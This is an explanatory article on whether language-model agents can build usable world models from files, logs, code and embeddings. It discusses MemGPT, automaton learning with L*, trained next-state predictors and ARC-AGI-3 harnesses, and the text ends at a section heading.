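# Can language-model agents build usable world models from files and saved embeddings, and what does this mean for long tasks?

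## What a world model is, and what files and embeddings can hold

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. At each turn, the model receives text, chooses an action or a tool call, and gets the result back as more text, until the task ends. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the text, tools and storage, and carries out the model's actions. Such agents browse websites, write software and play games. Many of these jobs are long-horizon tasks, with hundreds or thousands of steps that build on earlier ones. An agent's success late in the job therefore depends partly on whether it can still access what it found near the start.

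A very small task shows the difficulty. An agent is in the west room of two, with a key on the floor and a locked door to the east room. It can only take the key, drop the key, unlock the door, or walk through the door. Nobody has told the agent that the door locks again whenever someone walks through. If the agent unlocks the door, drops the key because it no longer seems useful, and walks east, it will be permanently trapped in the east room.

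The model can get information about these rooms from its context window or its weights. The context window is the text it can attend to in a single call, including its instructions, recent actions and their results, and whatever else the harness adds. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the agent works. Neither is well suited to storing a discovery about a door. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that changing even a single fact in the weights requires retraining or some kind of editing, which risks side effects elsewhere, while the context is finite and ends with the session. Once the discovery drops out of the window, it is lost unless the agent or the harness has saved it in external memory, which is anything stored outside the weights and the window that the agent can read later.

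Longer context windows delay the problem. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Memory* that limits grew from tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to more than a million in two years. But work over many sessions outgrows any fixed limit, the computation needed to process a prompt rises with the square of its length, and models routinely miss facts in the middle of a long text.

### State and rules

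The idea of a world model comes from psychology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, and to Tolman, whose rats, having learned a maze, took shortcuts they had never walked. Machine-learning researchers use the term for something narrower. In the plain version that Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, give, a world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, write this as a function:

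ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. To use such a function, an agent needs the state (what is true now) and the rules (how actions change the state).

For the two rooms, the state has three entries: where the agent is (west or east), where the key is (west, east or in hand), and whether the door is locked. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible states. With four actions, there are 48 pairs of state and action, and M must predict the result of each. A few rules cover them all. The agent can take the key if they are in the same room, and dropping it leaves it in that room. The agent can unlock the door with the key in hand and walk through if the door is unlocked, which locks it again. Any other attempt changes nothing. With these rules, an agent that has tried only four of the 48 pairs could in principle predict the other 44, which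 it could not do from a record of those four alone.

An agent receives observations and never the state itself, which makes the state hard to determine. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change a computer's state without producing any informative output. Similarly, an agent in the east room cannot see a key that it left in the west room. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) observes that the state of a realistic environment may also be too large to write into one prompt. A context assembled in advance may therefore lack the information a prediction depends on.

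Some of what M needs is in the weights already. Any current model has learned from its training text that keys open locks, and developers also train models directly to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the next observation in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that strong models that rely on prompting alone have only modest success at predicting the less trivial transitions in text games, while models fine-tuned on recorded play predict one step ahead with about 99% accuracy in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Yann LeCun holds that models that generate text token by token lack world models in principle.

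Whoever is right about that, no training text contains the fact that this particular door relocks, or that the key is now in the agent's hand. The agent has to learn both during the task. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* draws a different distinction, using "world model" for what the weights contain and "world state" for what exists only in the context. That distinction is sensible for discussing training, but it has no category for a rule the agent learns during the task, such as that the door relocks. External memory has to hold such rules as well as facts about the present.

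### Four forms of external memory

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides agent memory into internal memory, held in the model's weights or activations, and external memory, held in data structures outside the model. The external memory designs that matter for world models take four forms: notes, interaction logs, programs and embedding stores.

Notes are prose files that the agent writes for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for Claude developers, describes how the model issues a command to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file in a memory directory. The developer's application carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text. The tool also adds a standing prompt instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that "your context window might be reset at any moment". The files contain whatever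 the model chose to record, including its mistakes.

An interaction log is a complete record of observations and actions. The harness writes it, so it contains none of the model's misjudgments, but also none of its conclusions. To find out where a key is, for example, a reader must apply every change in the log in order.

A program can hold the rules as code. *Code World Model* (2026) describes an earlier system, WorldCoder, in which a language-model agent writes its world model as a Python program and refines it by interacting with the environment. In a prompt that *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reproduces, the state of a grid world is a record with the agent's position, its direction, the object it carries and the grid itself, and the model's job is to write the function that turns one such record into the next. For the two rooms a simulator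 of this kind takes a few lines:

```python
def step(state, action):
    s = dict(state)
    if action == "take key" and s["key"] == s["agent"]:
        s["key"] = "in hand"
    elif action == "drop key" and s["key"] == "in hand":
        s["key"] = s["agent"]
    elif action == "unlock" and s["key"] == "in hand":
        s["door"] = "unlocked"
    elif action == "walk through" and s["door"] == "unlocked":
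        s["agent"] = "east" if s["agent"] == "west" else "west"
        s["door"] = "locked"
    return s
```

The agent can backtest such a program, which means running it over the log and checking whether it predicts what happened. A version without the line that relocks the door would fail the backtest as soon as the log contained a failed attempt to walk back.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or an image, computed so that similar items get similar numbers. An embedding store returns the saved items whose numbers are closest to those of a query. In the simplest systems that Omri and colleagues examined, software splits the history into chunks and indexes each one, without a language model deciding what to keep. It adds new chunks without replacing the old ones.

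Suppose the agent has taken the key, unlocked the door, walked east, then tried and failed to walk back. The four forms would hold roughly the following.

| Form | Who writes it | What it holds about the key and the door | What it takes to get a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model | "Door locks itself after each crossing, so keep the key. Now: east room, key in hand, door locked." | The model reads the file and reasons from it |
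| Interaction log | The harness | "1: take key, taken. 2: unlock, the lock opens. 3: walk through, you are in the east room. 4: walk through, the door is locked." | The model works out both the rule and the present state from the record |
| Program | The model | The function above, with the record: agent east, key in hand, door locked | The computer runs the function |
| Embedding store | The harness, with an embedding model | Each line of the log, beside its list of numbers | The store returns lines similar to the query, and the model reasons from those |

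The last column matters most. Li and colleagues separate systems in which the language model is itself the world model from systems in which it writes one. With notes, logs and embeddings, the language model still computes the next state, and the saved text is one of its inputs. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that learns games this way. Its model predicts the next state from the current state, a candidate action and its written understanding of the rules so far. A file of notes therefore can't predict anything on its own, and even good notes will lead to bad predictions if the model applies them badly. A program is closer to being a world model by itself because it returns the same next state whoever runs it, but it still needs the right current state as input.

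Code is reliable only when an environment's workings can be described exactly, as a lock's can. For something like a customer's patience, which cannot be described that way, Li and colleagues would expect prose. Prose is easy for a model to write and read, but it does little to enforce consistency or completeness.

### MemGPT

The design in which the model manages its own memory goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). Context windows were then a severe constraint. The first Llama model could take in about 2,000 tokens, and GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 at release. *MemGPT* borrows a solution from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer physically has by moving data between fast memory and disk. It calls the prompt the "main context" and everything else the "external context", and the model moves data between the two by calling functions.

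Later systems keep much of MemGPT's procedure. When the prompt reaches, say, 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning, and the model can use the remaining room to save important information. When the window is full, the harness removes a share of the messages, for instance half, and replaces them with a summary. The removed messages stay in a database that the system writes automatically and the model can search. So MemGPT already combined two of the forms above, an interaction log and the model's own notes. Letta, one of the ten systems in the study by Omri and colleagues, implements the same design.

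In one test of MemGPT, Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about earlier chat sessions. It answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those sessions and 92.5% when it could search the full history through MemGPT. This is a very large gain in recall, but the task did not require the model to predict the result of an action.

### Four tests of a usable world model

How would one tell that saved material works as a world model? Success at the task is an unreliable sign. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, begin from the doubt that agents which perform well may be relying on local patterns and shallow heuristics. The survey by Li and colleagues cites work in which task success fell sharply as tasks got harder while the agents' measured understanding of the environment stayed fairly stable, so the two can come apart. Four tests together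 give a better picture:

1. Prediction: the agent correctly predicts transitions that it has not yet seen.
2. Current state: after things have changed, the memory gives the state as it is now.
3. Removal: the agent does worse when someone takes the memory away.
4. Transfer: the memory helps in a new situation.

In the prediction test, the agent in the east room must say what will happen if it unlocks the door, drops the key and walks west. The log contains no such event, so the right answer (it will be in the west room, with the key locked in the east room) has to come from the rule. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark built on this principle, with 129 problems set in small grid worlds. The agent first explores a world that offers no rewards, so it cannot later simply repeat actions that were rewarded. It then faces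 a challenge in a second world derived from the first, such as bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement. A correct prediction still proves little if the model's weights would have supplied it anyway, as they would for an ordinary door.

The current-state test detects another kind of error, stale memory, which is a saved claim that was once true but no longer holds. For example, "The key is on the floor of the west room" was true at the start and false one action later. Even with correct rules, the simulator above will make wrong predictions if it starts from a stale record. In a long task, later steps then build on the mistake.

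Removal is the easiest of the tests to run, and researchers run it often. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a study in which an agent had to find an object in one of several closed drawers that looked the same wherever the object was. Over 202 task chains, it chose correctly 53% of the time without memory and 100% of the time with it. The experiment did not include a live harness writing and retrieving the memory, so it measures how much correct memory helps an agent, not whether the agent would have produced it. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, removing the long-term memory of an agent named Agent-S2 cut its success rate from 45% to 25% on 40 tasks, a drop of eight tasks. As a control, Huang and colleagues give their agent without memory the same prompt with an empty slot where the retrieved text would go, so any difference must come from the content.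 Yet a memory can pass the removal test without being a world model. For example, a file containing only a keypad code would pass if the agent needed that code to open a door.

Rules transfer to new settings better than saved sequences of actions do. Suppose the agent moves to another building, with three such doors and the key in a drawer. The old state is useless there. A saved sequence of actions (take, unlock, walk) fails at the first step because there is no key on the floor, but the rule about relocking still applies and still prevents the fatal mistake. Doors in the new building may also behave differently. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modeling for systems that notice when their predictions fail, find the cause, and save a correction that they have checked before relying on it.

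### Recall of past text

Most published evaluations of agent memory use none of these tests. Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 systems and found that two collections of questions about past dialogues, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, accounted for 62% of all benchmark uses. For the agent in the two rooms, a question of this kind might be "Where was the key when you first arrived?" The agent can answer by finding the sentence and copying it. The question is about a past state, so the agent doesn't have to predict a transition. Removing the memory would lower the score, but the score measures only answers, not how well the agent performs a task. The agent also doesn't have to apply the knowledge to a new situation.

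Questions about facts that a later passage overrides come closest, because answering them requires the latest version. Huang and colleagues include a set of these, but the newer fact is given in the text. In the two rooms, the agent gets no message that the door has locked again behind it and has to work that out from the rule and its own last action.

The gap shows up in measurements. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks that run over several sessions and average 57 actions each. Later sessions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has bought a 75-inch television must later choose a stand that fits it. Agents that score near the maximum on LoCoMo did poorly on these tasks. The best form of memory can also depend on the task. In one set of comparisons by Huang and colleagues, using Qwen3-32B, a graph linking people and things did best on questions about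 dialogue, while a memory of short strategies distilled from earlier attempts did best on simulated household tasks. Retrieving more items helped the model answer the dialogue questions but led to worse decisions in the household tasks. As the retrieved block grew, one model's attention shifted away from the rest of the context. The answer to a question about the past is in that block, but an agent choosing its next action also needs to attend to its current situation.

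## Working out a hidden machine by asking questions

Menaged and colleagues run the prediction test in an environment with no familiar content, so the model can't answer from knowledge stored in its weights. The environment has a few unnamed states and two possible actions, the letters a and b. The agent has to work out the complete rules by experiment.

The environment is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting states. For every state and letter, a transition rule gives exactly one next state:

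δ(state, letter) = next state

The machine reads a string letter by letter from the start state and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. The rule δ corresponds to the function M in the previous section, with letters as actions. The agent observes only whether the machine accepts or rejects a string.

The agent can ask two kinds of question about the hidden machine. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines both for unknown sets in general. In a membership query, the agent submits a string and learns whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, the agent submits a whole machine of its own and is either told that it is right or given a counterexample, a string on which the two machines disagree. An equivalence query is a very strict test of prediction, because the agent's machine must match the hidden one on every possible string.

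An exploring agent can already make something like a membership query by starting over, carrying out some actions, and looking at the result. This isn't always possible, since the agent trapped in the east room can't start over. Nothing in ordinary work resembles an equivalence query, because an agent can't submit its theory of how a website works and be shown a mistake in it.

### Strings with an even number of a's

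Suppose the hidden machine accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's. The agent asks about five strings, starting with the empty string (ε).

| String | Accepted? | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | The start state is accepting |
| a | no | This is a second state, different from the start |
| aa | yes | From the second state, a seems to lead back to the start |
| b | yes | From the start, b seems to change nothing |
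| ab | no | From the second state, b seems to change nothing |

The rows for ε and a differ, so the machine has at least two states. If both strings led to the same state, the machine would give the same answer for both. Each of the other three rows matches one of these two, which fills in the transitions and gives the agent a complete two-state machine to propose. An equivalence query confirms it, bringing the total to six queries.

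Matching rows are weaker evidence than differing ones, which is why the table uses the word "seems". D'Souza (2020), in a set of lecture slides titled *Model Learning*, works through an example where this matters, the language of strings in which the number of a's and the number of b's are both even. The same five questions again produce only two kinds of row, so the learner proposes a two-state machine. It receives the counterexample bb, which the hidden machine accepts and the proposed one rejects. The strings a and b had looked alike because the hidden machine rejects both, but when another a is added to each, it accepts aa and rejects ba. The learner therefore adds a second column to its table to record the answer for each string with an a added to the end. Another counterexample leads to a third column. The table then has four different rows, and the learner's third proposal, a four-state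 machine, is correct.

### L* and the number of queries

This procedure is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm keeps a table whose rows are strings that lead to states and whose columns are endings to try after them. If adding a letter to one of its state strings produces a row that matches no existing state, it adds a state. If two strings have the same row but behave differently after one more letter, it adds the ending that separates them. When neither case applies, it proposes a machine, then adds any counterexample and its prefixes to the table.

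Every counterexample forces at least one new state, so learning a machine with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. For membership queries, the survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives an upper bound on the order of k·m·n², where k is the number of letters and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Later algorithms reduced this to k·n² + n·log m. One later algorithm, TTT, avoids many redundant queries by replacing the table with a decision tree.

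These numbers are small for a problem with infinitely many possible strings, and they depend heavily on the counterexamples. A machine that accepts only one secret string of length n, like a combination lock, has n + 2 states. Angluin shows that if equivalence queries return only yes or no, any method needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, or 127 for a nine-state lock. With counterexamples, the learner can propose a machine that accepts nothing and get the secret string in reply.

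Engineers who use these algorithms on real devices have no such oracle, so they run a batch of test strings instead and can't be sure that the final model is right. A 2017 review by Frits Vaandrager, excerpted in D'Souza's slides, describes a project that learned models of bank cards this way. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, and the resulting models had four to eight states, so even machines this small can describe real devices. For an agent, the batch of tests is a backtest with new experiments added. A backtest on an existing log is weaker because it can only catch mistakes about things the agent has already tried.

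### Six models against the algorithms

Menaged and colleagues tested six models on 80 hidden machines with two to nine states. They based each machine's query limit on the number of queries L* or TTT needed to solve it, whichever was fewer. Both algorithms solved every machine.

The models did much worse on machines with more states. Menaged and colleagues report 85% success on machines with four or five states for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned before only some of its steps. The three models that ran without reasoning (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) solved no machines with four or more states, though GPT-5.4's result is a poor guide to its abilities because its thinking was switched off. On machines with eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time. These results are from June 2026, and newer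 models may well do better.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the machines when it was allowed only as many queries as the better classic algorithm, and 55% when it was allowed twice as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less from the larger budget, but it still used about 46% more queries than TTT on the eight- and nine-state machines it solved.

A model can beat the algorithms on easy machines. One hidden machine accepted every string containing at least one b. Gemini first proposed a machine that accepts nothing and got the counterexample bba, then one that accepts everything and got aaa. Its third proposal was right. L* needed six queries and TTT needed nine. Gemini was guessing rules that can be described briefly in words, which is a good strategy when such a rule exists. A randomly generated machine with nine states usually has no such description, and Gemini's lack of a systematic method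 then hurts its performance.

The models were also clearly not reproducing L* from their training data. No model ever produced the same sequence of queries as a classic algorithm. In 92.5% of its runs, Gemini made more equivalence queries than the machine had states, which L* never does. Its successive proposals also sometimes shrank, whereas those of L* only grow.

### How the runs failed

Llama's attempt at the same "contains a b" machine is a small example of the typical problem. Its second query showed that the machine rejects the string a. Five queries later, Llama proposed a machine that accepts every non-empty string, including a. The counterexample it received showed that the real machine also rejects aa, but Llama used its next query to ask whether the machine accepts aa.

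Across all runs, Menaged and colleagues counted a membership query as wasted if it repeated an earlier one, and an equivalence query as wasted if it repeated an earlier proposal or contradicted an answer already received. The share of wasted queries rose with the length of the run for every model. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of queries were wasted even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent of the six. The classic algorithms are designed never to make such queries.

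They also checked whether each failed run had gathered enough information, by giving its record of answers to three older algorithms that infer a machine from a fixed set of examples. If any of the three recovered the hidden machine, the run counted as a reasoning failure, because the model had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. If none did, it counted as a planning failure, on the assumption that the model had asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways, and the weaker models' failures were mostly planning failures. The split is approximate because the algorithms can miss a machine even when the evidence determines it.

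### What this says about files

The agents' only tools were the two queries. They had no files and could not run code. The prompt told them to output exactly one tool call per step, with no explanation. The full history of queries and answers stayed in the context window, but any reasoning a model did before a query was gone by the next one. It therefore had to work out the machine again from that history at every step.

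Each agent had a complete, correct interaction log in its context but no notes, so the experiment is not evidence against notes or programs. It does show that a perfect log was not enough for these models, which still contradicted entries and missed conclusions that an old algorithm could draw. Moving the log to a file would not have helped, because the models had not lost any of it.

Keeping the table in a file, with one row per suspected state, might have helped the agent check each proposal without starting from scratch. Code should help more, since L* is a short program that an agent with a Python interpreter could write and use to choose its queries. Nobody tested either option here, though *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) gives agents a file system and Python for unknown games.

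*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* reports how often a single call to a language model turned examples into a program that was right for every state and action of a small grid world. In four simple worlds, between 82% and 88% of the programs were exact. In another world, Unlock, 5 of 46 were exact, and in versions of Minesweeper, none of 149 were. Exact programs did not guarantee good play. In a world with four rooms, 40 of 49 programs were exact, yet agents using this set of programs earned an average return of 0.049 out of a possible 0.639. Those agents were limited by hidden-state tracking and planning.

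### Models trained to predict the next state

One response is to train the model on the environment beforehand. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play through text environments tens of thousands of times, then trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response. They measured how often the predictions exactly matched the real responses. The last column of the table reports results for whole tasks. An agent first plays inside the world model, and then the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly, averaged over seven agents.

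| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Replay ratio, trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (school science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
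| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

The trained model performs best despite being much smaller, and in the first three environments its predictions also stay consistent over whole tasks. WebShop is harder because the model can't work out from the rules of a shop which products a search will return. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

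The ALFWorld and SciWorld figures are inflated because the world model received a full description of the initial state, including things the agent could not see, such as the contents of closed drawers. Exact matching also penalises correct predictions that are worded differently, which probably explains part of the low scores for prompted models. *MemWM* (2026), which uses some of the same environments, treats exact match and word overlap as inadequate and scores the predicted state in a structured form.

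The trained models did help agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so agents simulated it first and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Every agent improved, though 50 checks were often worse than a few. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *From Word to World* also reports a 15% gain on SciWorld when an agent learns to predict the environment before reinforcement learning on the task.

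*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) takes this second route, training the acting model itself. The model acts, then predicts what followed each action. Software compares embeddings of the predicted and actual next states and gives the model a reward of 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise, so the model isn't penalized for different wording. The embeddings are used only for this comparison, and the agent has no store of them to consult later. On ALFWorld, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. Followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the tasks, it reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training the same model to reproduce the next state word for word at first cut its success rate to 2.8%.

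These results don't settle what an agent with fixed weights can do. In *From Word to World*, accuracy in the structured environments levelled off at around 20,000 recorded attempts, and training on those attempts changed the model's weights. An agent that walks through a door and hears it lock has one attempt to learn from, and its weights don't change. The table's three-example column is the closest match to this situation, because text from a file would reach the model in the same way as those examples. They helped considerably in three environments and not at all in the other two. Some of the benefit in those three may come from seeing the expected format.

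Training beforehand also assumes that the rules will stay the same. In business software, each customer configures its own rules and later changes them. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* argues that trained world models fail when this happens, and proposes agents that discover the current rules while they work. This makes predictions more robust when those rules are available to read. The hidden automaton is harder because the agent can't read the rules and has to infer them from the results of its own actions.

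## Writing a simulator of an unknown game: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 to test whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. The problem is much like the hidden automaton problem, except that researchers have let agents save files and run code while they play.

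At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of available actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. The possible actions are four directions, an "interact" key, a click on a cell, undo and reset, though many games allow only some of these. In a game called tu93, the agent has to cross a maze and disarm turrets on the way. In g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the path the agent just took, and the agent must plan its runs so that ghosts hold switches open. The agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by trying actions and watching what changes.

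Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, with six to ten in each game. ARC Prize keeps other games hidden, in a semi-private set and a fully private one. The public games are easier, and models trained after March may have seen them. Most of the experiments on memory used only the public games, so their scores are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a new game. The scores are still useful for comparing two versions of the same agent.

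### The score

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time:

level score = min((human actions / agent actions)², 1.15)

The human action count is the median among the people who completed the level. If that median is 20 and the agent needs 40 actions, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25. If the agent needs only 10, its score is capped at 1.15. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, so an agent that finishes only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, gets 1/21 of the points, or 4.8%. Fast levels can make up for slow ones, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%.

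The scoring is harsh, since an agent that completes every level of every game with twice the human number of actions gets only 25%. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would have scored 48%. Experiments and resets in the game lower the score, but thinking and running code do not, so an agent has an advantage if it can try actions in a simulator first.

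### How Schema builds a simulator

Zeng and colleagues designed their harness, Schema, around this idea. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schema runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaces the usual tools with twelve of its own.

The agent first has to identify the objects in a grid of 4,096 colored cells. It might decide that the blue square is the player, the gray cells are walls and the bar at the bottom is a timer. Then it writes a Python function, `step(grid, action)`, that returns the next grid. Suppose its first version moves the blue square one cell for each key press. After 30 moves, the agent backtests the function on them and finds two wrong predictions. Both times, the square was next to a gray cell and did not move. The agent adds a rule that gray cells block movement, and the function now predicts all 30 moves correctly.

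With a working function, the agent can plan without touching the game. It uses breadth-first search, which tries every single action in the simulator, then every sequence of two actions, and so on until one reaches the goal. A minimal version of both tools looks like this:

```python
from collections import deque

def backtest(log):
    return [(before, action) for before, action, after in log
            if step(before, action) != after]

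def plan(start, solved, actions):
    queue, seen = deque([(start, [])]), {start}
    while queue:
        grid, path = queue.popleft()
        if solved(grid):
            return path
        for action in actions:
            new = step(grid, action)
            if new not in seen:
                seen.add(new)
                queue.append((new, path + [action]))
```

The `seen` set keeps the search manageable. With four possible moves, there are more than a million sequences of ten actions. But a single square on this grid has at most 4,096 positions, and the search visits each only once. It also returns the shortest plan, which matters when the score falls with the square of the number of actions. The agent then carries out the plan in the real game. If something unexpected happens, the agent adds that transition to the record and revises `step`.

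The agent can still get `solved` wrong, because it has to guess the goal. In a game like g50t, two identical grids can lead to different results depending on which path a ghost is replaying, so the agent also has to track variables that it can't see on the screen. If the blue square has never touched a red cell, `step` may treat red as ordinary floor and still pass the backtest, and the shortest plan may then cross red cells.

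A program can even pass a backtest without containing any rules. A table of every recorded grid, action and result would reproduce the log perfectly but couldn't predict the result of any move outside it. The test must also require every cell to match. Most cells don't change in a typical move, so a program that always predicts "no change" would get nearly all of them right.

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the same games. Second attempts raised both Schema scores. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score.

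### WorldModeler and Arcgentica

WorldModeler, by Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET, takes a similar approach in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A prompt of about 600 lines instructs the agent to write a Python simulator and keep it up to date, and two subagents help with tasks such as analyzing animations. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes a later, simpler version in which the agent's program must also draw the screen. A supplied checker replays every recorded attempt since level 1 and compares all 4,096 cells after each action. Another checker confirms that the agent's planner can win the completed levels inside the simulator. The agent may paint over a visual detail it can't explain, but the checker issues a warning when it does, and the prompt calls such patches debt.

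Arcgentica, from Symbolica AI, divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator gives tasks to an Explorer, a Theorist, a Tester and a Solver, and all of them update a shared database of hypotheses and findings. Arcgentica's saved conclusions are closer to notes, while the other two harnesses are organized around a program.

### PRO-LONG: a log and a way to search it

Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, used almost none of this machinery. Their harness, PRO-LONG, runs ordinary Claude Code or Codex with a prompt of about 30 lines that contains no instruction to write a simulator. After every action, the harness adds an entry to a text file with the action number, level, attempt and score, the agent's short summary of its plan, the action and the resulting board. It never deletes or summarizes an entry.

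At each turn, the agent studies this log and writes a list of up to 20 actions, which the harness carries out before calling the agent again. The prompt recommends one or two actions when the agent is testing a guess and longer lists once a sequence has proved reliable. It also tells the agent to examine the log with code, because models make mistakes when they read whole boards as text. Logs for g50t grew past 320,000 lines, far more than fits in a context window, but an agent can still find the actions that completed a level by using the search command grep to locate every change in the score.

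The comparison agent had the same tools but no log. It saw the current board in its prompt and could save boards or notes of its own. Both agents had 500 actions per game. The log raised the average scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points, with a mean gain of 18.0 points. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

Fox and colleagues also rescored the published runs of the three specialized harnesses under the same 500-action limit:

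| Model in PRO-LONG | PRO-LONG | Specialized harness | Billed tokens, specialized harness relative to PRO-LONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, average of single runs | 42.4% | Arcgentica: 39.0% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5, average of single runs | 41.2% | WorldModeler: 45.1% | 5.8 times |
| Claude Fable 5, better of two runs | 82.1% | Schema, with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5: 84.4% | 4.2 times |

Billed tokens are tokens weighted by price. The harnesses that require a simulator stayed two to four points ahead, at several times the cost. With 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG and Fable 5 averaged 94.6% for about $1,500. Rerunning some of the games and keeping the better result raised the score to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750. Schema scored 99% at a cost of at least $6,447, counting only the runs its developers kept. A few hard games account for most of PRO-LONG's cost, and one of them cost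 $298.

All of these scores depend heavily on luck. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs of PRO-LONG, but taking its best run on each game gives 60.1%. Because repeated attempts can raise a score this much, Schema's rerun rule matters when comparing its 99% with a score from single runs.

### Taking PRO-LONG apart

To find out what produced the gain, Fox and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time, mostly with GPT-5.5.

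They first shortened the log to the last 25 actions. The agent then scored lower than with the full log but higher than with no log, so old entries were useful as well as recent ones. The differences grew when they compared the best of several runs. If the full log had only made the agent more consistent, extra attempts should have reduced the differences. The agent with the full log apparently solved games that the others rarely solved.

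Next, they kept the full log and varied the tools for using it:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Read, plus pattern search with grep | 27.2% |
| Read and grep, plus Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus tools to write and edit files | 41.2% |

Python made by far the largest difference, at 11.1 points. The writing and editing tools, which an agent would normally use to keep notes, added 2.9 points.

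A further test deleted the agent's saved files but kept its tools. Normally the workspace persists, so the agent can return to its notes and scripts. When the harness emptied the workspace before every call, leaving only the log, PRO-LONG's score went from 41.2% to 40.7%, well within the uncertainty of about 3.5 points. The agent without a log depended more on its files, and its score fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. It also used 30.3% of its tool calls to write files, compared with 4.6% for the agent with a log.

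The log also made up for a smaller context window. Codex normally summarizes its conversation at 244,000 tokens. Lowering this limit to 64,000 left PRO-LONG at 44.3%, slightly above its usual score, while the agent without a log got steadily worse. The model Kimi K3 showed the same pattern in a much simpler harness when its limit fell from a million tokens to 100,000. But the smaller window hardly saved any money. It nearly halved the input tokens, but fewer of them qualified for the discount on repeated text, so each game still used about 7 million billed tokens.

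The benefit varied by game. Both agents did well in two games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters. In m0r0, where the agent steers two blocks through a maze, PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%.

### Whether the record or the written model does the work

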